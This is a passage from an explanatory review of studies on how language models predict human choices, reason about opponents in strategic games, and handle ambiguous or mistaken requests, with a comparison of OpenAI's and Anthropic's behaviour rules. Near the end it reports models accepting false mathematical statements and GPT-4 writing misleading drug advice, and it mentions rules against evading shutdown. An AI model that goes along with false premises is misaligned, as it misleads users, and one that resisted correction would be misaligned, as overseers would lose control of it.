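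Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices but didn't always make the predictions more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo and both Llama models, the average squared error went up. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a model that expects everyone to choose it has picked the right favorite but is 40 percentage points off. (With reasoning, Liu and colleagues collected only one yes-or-no prediction per problem, which exaggerates this effect, but the results were similar when they asked for percentages.)

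An assistant that predicted people this way would expect nobody to be careless in the confirmation game, so it would always act at once, even if careless requests were common enough to make asking the better choice.

People sometimes pass up the highest average payout on purpose. Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, perhaps because they dislike risk. An assistant that treated this as a mistake would "correct" a choice the person meant to make.

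The models could represent a less rational chooser. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The error therefore seems to lie in the model's assumptions about people in particular.

In a second experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices, as an assistant must. They compared 47 choices among sets of candies and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular candy. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Psychologists have found that people make such inferences as if others were rational, although people often act irrationally. The model therefore interprets choices much as another person would. This helps when someone acts in order to be understood, but a user who types the wrong folder name needs an assistant that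 suspects a mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to behave as people expect and a separate one to predict what people do. The models they studied date from 2024 and are now far behind the best ones. Later studies mostly look at models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These results don't show whether newer models still expect people to choose the better gamble almost every time.

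### Working out how far a partner thinks ahead

An assistant that starts with the wrong expectation about a user could still correct it by watching what the user does. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this ability with games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Many familiar games lack this property; in some bargaining games, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player.

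In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player who is exactly two below the other gets 24 extra points, and one who is exactly one below gets 8. Level 0 names 70, level 1 names 68, level 2 names 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a second game, five players sit in a ring, and the best numbers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model can't find them by repeatedly subtracting the same amount. The other two games are an auction in which the loser also pays and a game in which two players claim shares of 20.

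The four models, all recent, were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, some of which were random errors. The table shows how often the models chose the right action when those errors were rare.

| Game | Told the level: Sonnet | Told the level: other three | Shown past moves: all four |
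|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Claims on 20 | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time in every game, and above level 4 it usually stopped one step short. It calculated each reply correctly but took the wrong number of steps. The other three models rarely made errors when given the level, so they could reason to a specified depth. They had much more trouble inferring that depth from behavior, except in the first game.

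When the past moves came from a level-0 opponent, the models often identified that opponent correctly in their written reasoning but then replied as if the opponent were several levels deeper, although the right answer needed only one step of reasoning. An assistant that made the same error could recognise that a user was typing without thinking and still treat the request as carefully planned. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also traces poor play to models failing to connect what they observe, what they believe and what they do.

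The models did worse still when the past moves were noisier, as real users' actions often are. They did better when their reasoning included a statement of what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek, for example, was right 21% of the time with such a statement and 10% without one. But the models may simply have written such statements more often in easier cases.

Older models also had trouble adapting to an opponent's habits. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. The first program repeated a move that had just won, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, people won 2.0 more rounds than this program, and the models won 4.5 more. The second program repeated a move that had just lost and switched after a win. People beat it by 6.4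 rounds on average, but the models lost to it by 6.4. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost by 20. People commonly repeat winning moves, so the models may have expected this program to do the same and failed to notice that it did the opposite.

Teo tested whether language models adapt over several rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The study covered 360 combinations of size and settings for Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024. People contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less in the last round, even when they were told in the prompt that it was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then keep to it, and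 that larger models recall a higher level.

This finding should worry designers who train an assistant with language models as simulated users. Raising the models' randomness setting reproduced some of the spread in people's choices, but not the mixture of reasoning depths behind it. An assistant trained this way might get little practice with people who learn, even if it sees plenty of random variation in choices.

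### Games in which people did better

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues organised a tournament of the Colonel Blotto game in late 2025, and people still had an advantage (*Not Yet*, 2026). Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the player who wins more states wins the game. An opponent can beat an even split of about 11 trips per state by giving up one state and putting more trips into the others, and a third player can beat that opponent by giving up two.

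In the largest round, 207 strategies from people competed against 207 from 26 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People took all of the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. About 27% of the models' strategies were close to an even split, compared with 7% of people's. Almost half the people concentrated on five states, which worked well, but only 19% of the models' strategies did.

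Dagaev and colleagues attribute people's success to good rules of thumb that suit the game whoever is playing. People could submit a different strategy for each round but hardly changed their play when models joined, so they didn't win by adjusting to their opponents. The participants were also volunteers interested in such puzzles, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they played.

Blotto is a contest, so results from it are weak evidence of how well models work together. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, including one in which models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. Ferraz and colleagues found the same weakness in small open models. They used all 144 possible games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes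 from worst to best. In the games with two equilibria, two Qwen 2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model coordinated in only 17% to 33% of pairings. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, coordinated in 44% to 56%, about the same as people.

Ferraz and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Using a simple statistical test on that activity, they could identify which option a model's own payoffs favored, but not which option the opponent's payoffs favored. The information about the opponent may exist in a form that the test can't detect. Still, the result fits the behavior of the first three models, which played roughly like level-1 players, who don't consider what the opponent wants. GPT-OSS played more like a level-2 player.

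### What the laboratories tell their assistants to do

An assistant picks up some of how it treats users in training, but developers also specify the behavior they want. OpenAI does this in a document called the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The table paraphrases what each company asks for.

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
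|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Look for the intention behind the words; give a robust answer or a safe guess and state the assumptions | Read the request neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Apparent mistake | Point out obvious errors and conflicts with the user's broader goals, then respect the user's decision | Voice concerns, then respect the user's wishes; mention other bugs in their code without necessarily fixing them |
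| Irreversible action | If the goal is unclear, be cautious and keep the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding low | Take special care before destructive actions |
| When to ask | When appropriate, given how unclear the request is and what a wrong guess would cost | When the ambiguity is genuine, and especially just before a destructive step; otherwise avoid holding up long tasks |

The rules on irreversible actions resemble the error-rate threshold for asking, $c/(c+s)$. Under both documents, an assistant should be more willing to ask as the possible damage grows, whereas the logit formula led to the opposite advice. But neither company gives an error rate, so the assistant has to estimate one itself. An assistant that expects users to choose the best option almost every time could follow the rules and still ask too rarely.

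OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on ambiguous instructions fall between the literal and the pragmatic assistant. Both companies want the assistant to infer more than the words state, but Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Pointing out an error and then leaving the decision to the user is close to the advice De Peuter and Kaski tested. On shutdown, both companies prefer something like a fixed rule. OpenAI tells its models not to make evading shutdown a goal, and Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, even when Claude disagrees.

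These matches are an interpretation, since neither company presents its rules as an application of game theory and the same sentence can fit more than one view. For example, "Take special care before destructive actions" could also come from an assistant trained with many clumsy partners.

### Do assistants ask, and do they notice mistakes?

Models from 2025 often fell short of these rules in tests. In Bila and colleagues' block-building task, for example, none of the three models came close to the best policy for asking questions.

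Coding assistants also seldom asked for missing information unless encouraged to, as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) found. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from bug descriptions and gave the assistants a simulated user who knew what was missing. The assistants solved more of the problems when they asked, but they had difficulty telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Merely telling such an assistant to ask more often will therefore also lead to more needless questions.

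False premises are harder to notice because the request seems complete. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) changed problems from mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the rate may be lower now. The test also covers only errors that a model can find by doing the mathematics, which excludes mistakes such as a user naming the wrong folder.

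Sometimes a model has the knowledge to spot a mistake in a request but carries it out anyway, as if the user had already checked it. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues told models that a brand-name drug had new side effects and asked them to write a note advising people to take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and the study used drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match. Three versions of GPT-4 wrote the note every time. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall what they knew about the drugs first, they refused most of the requests.
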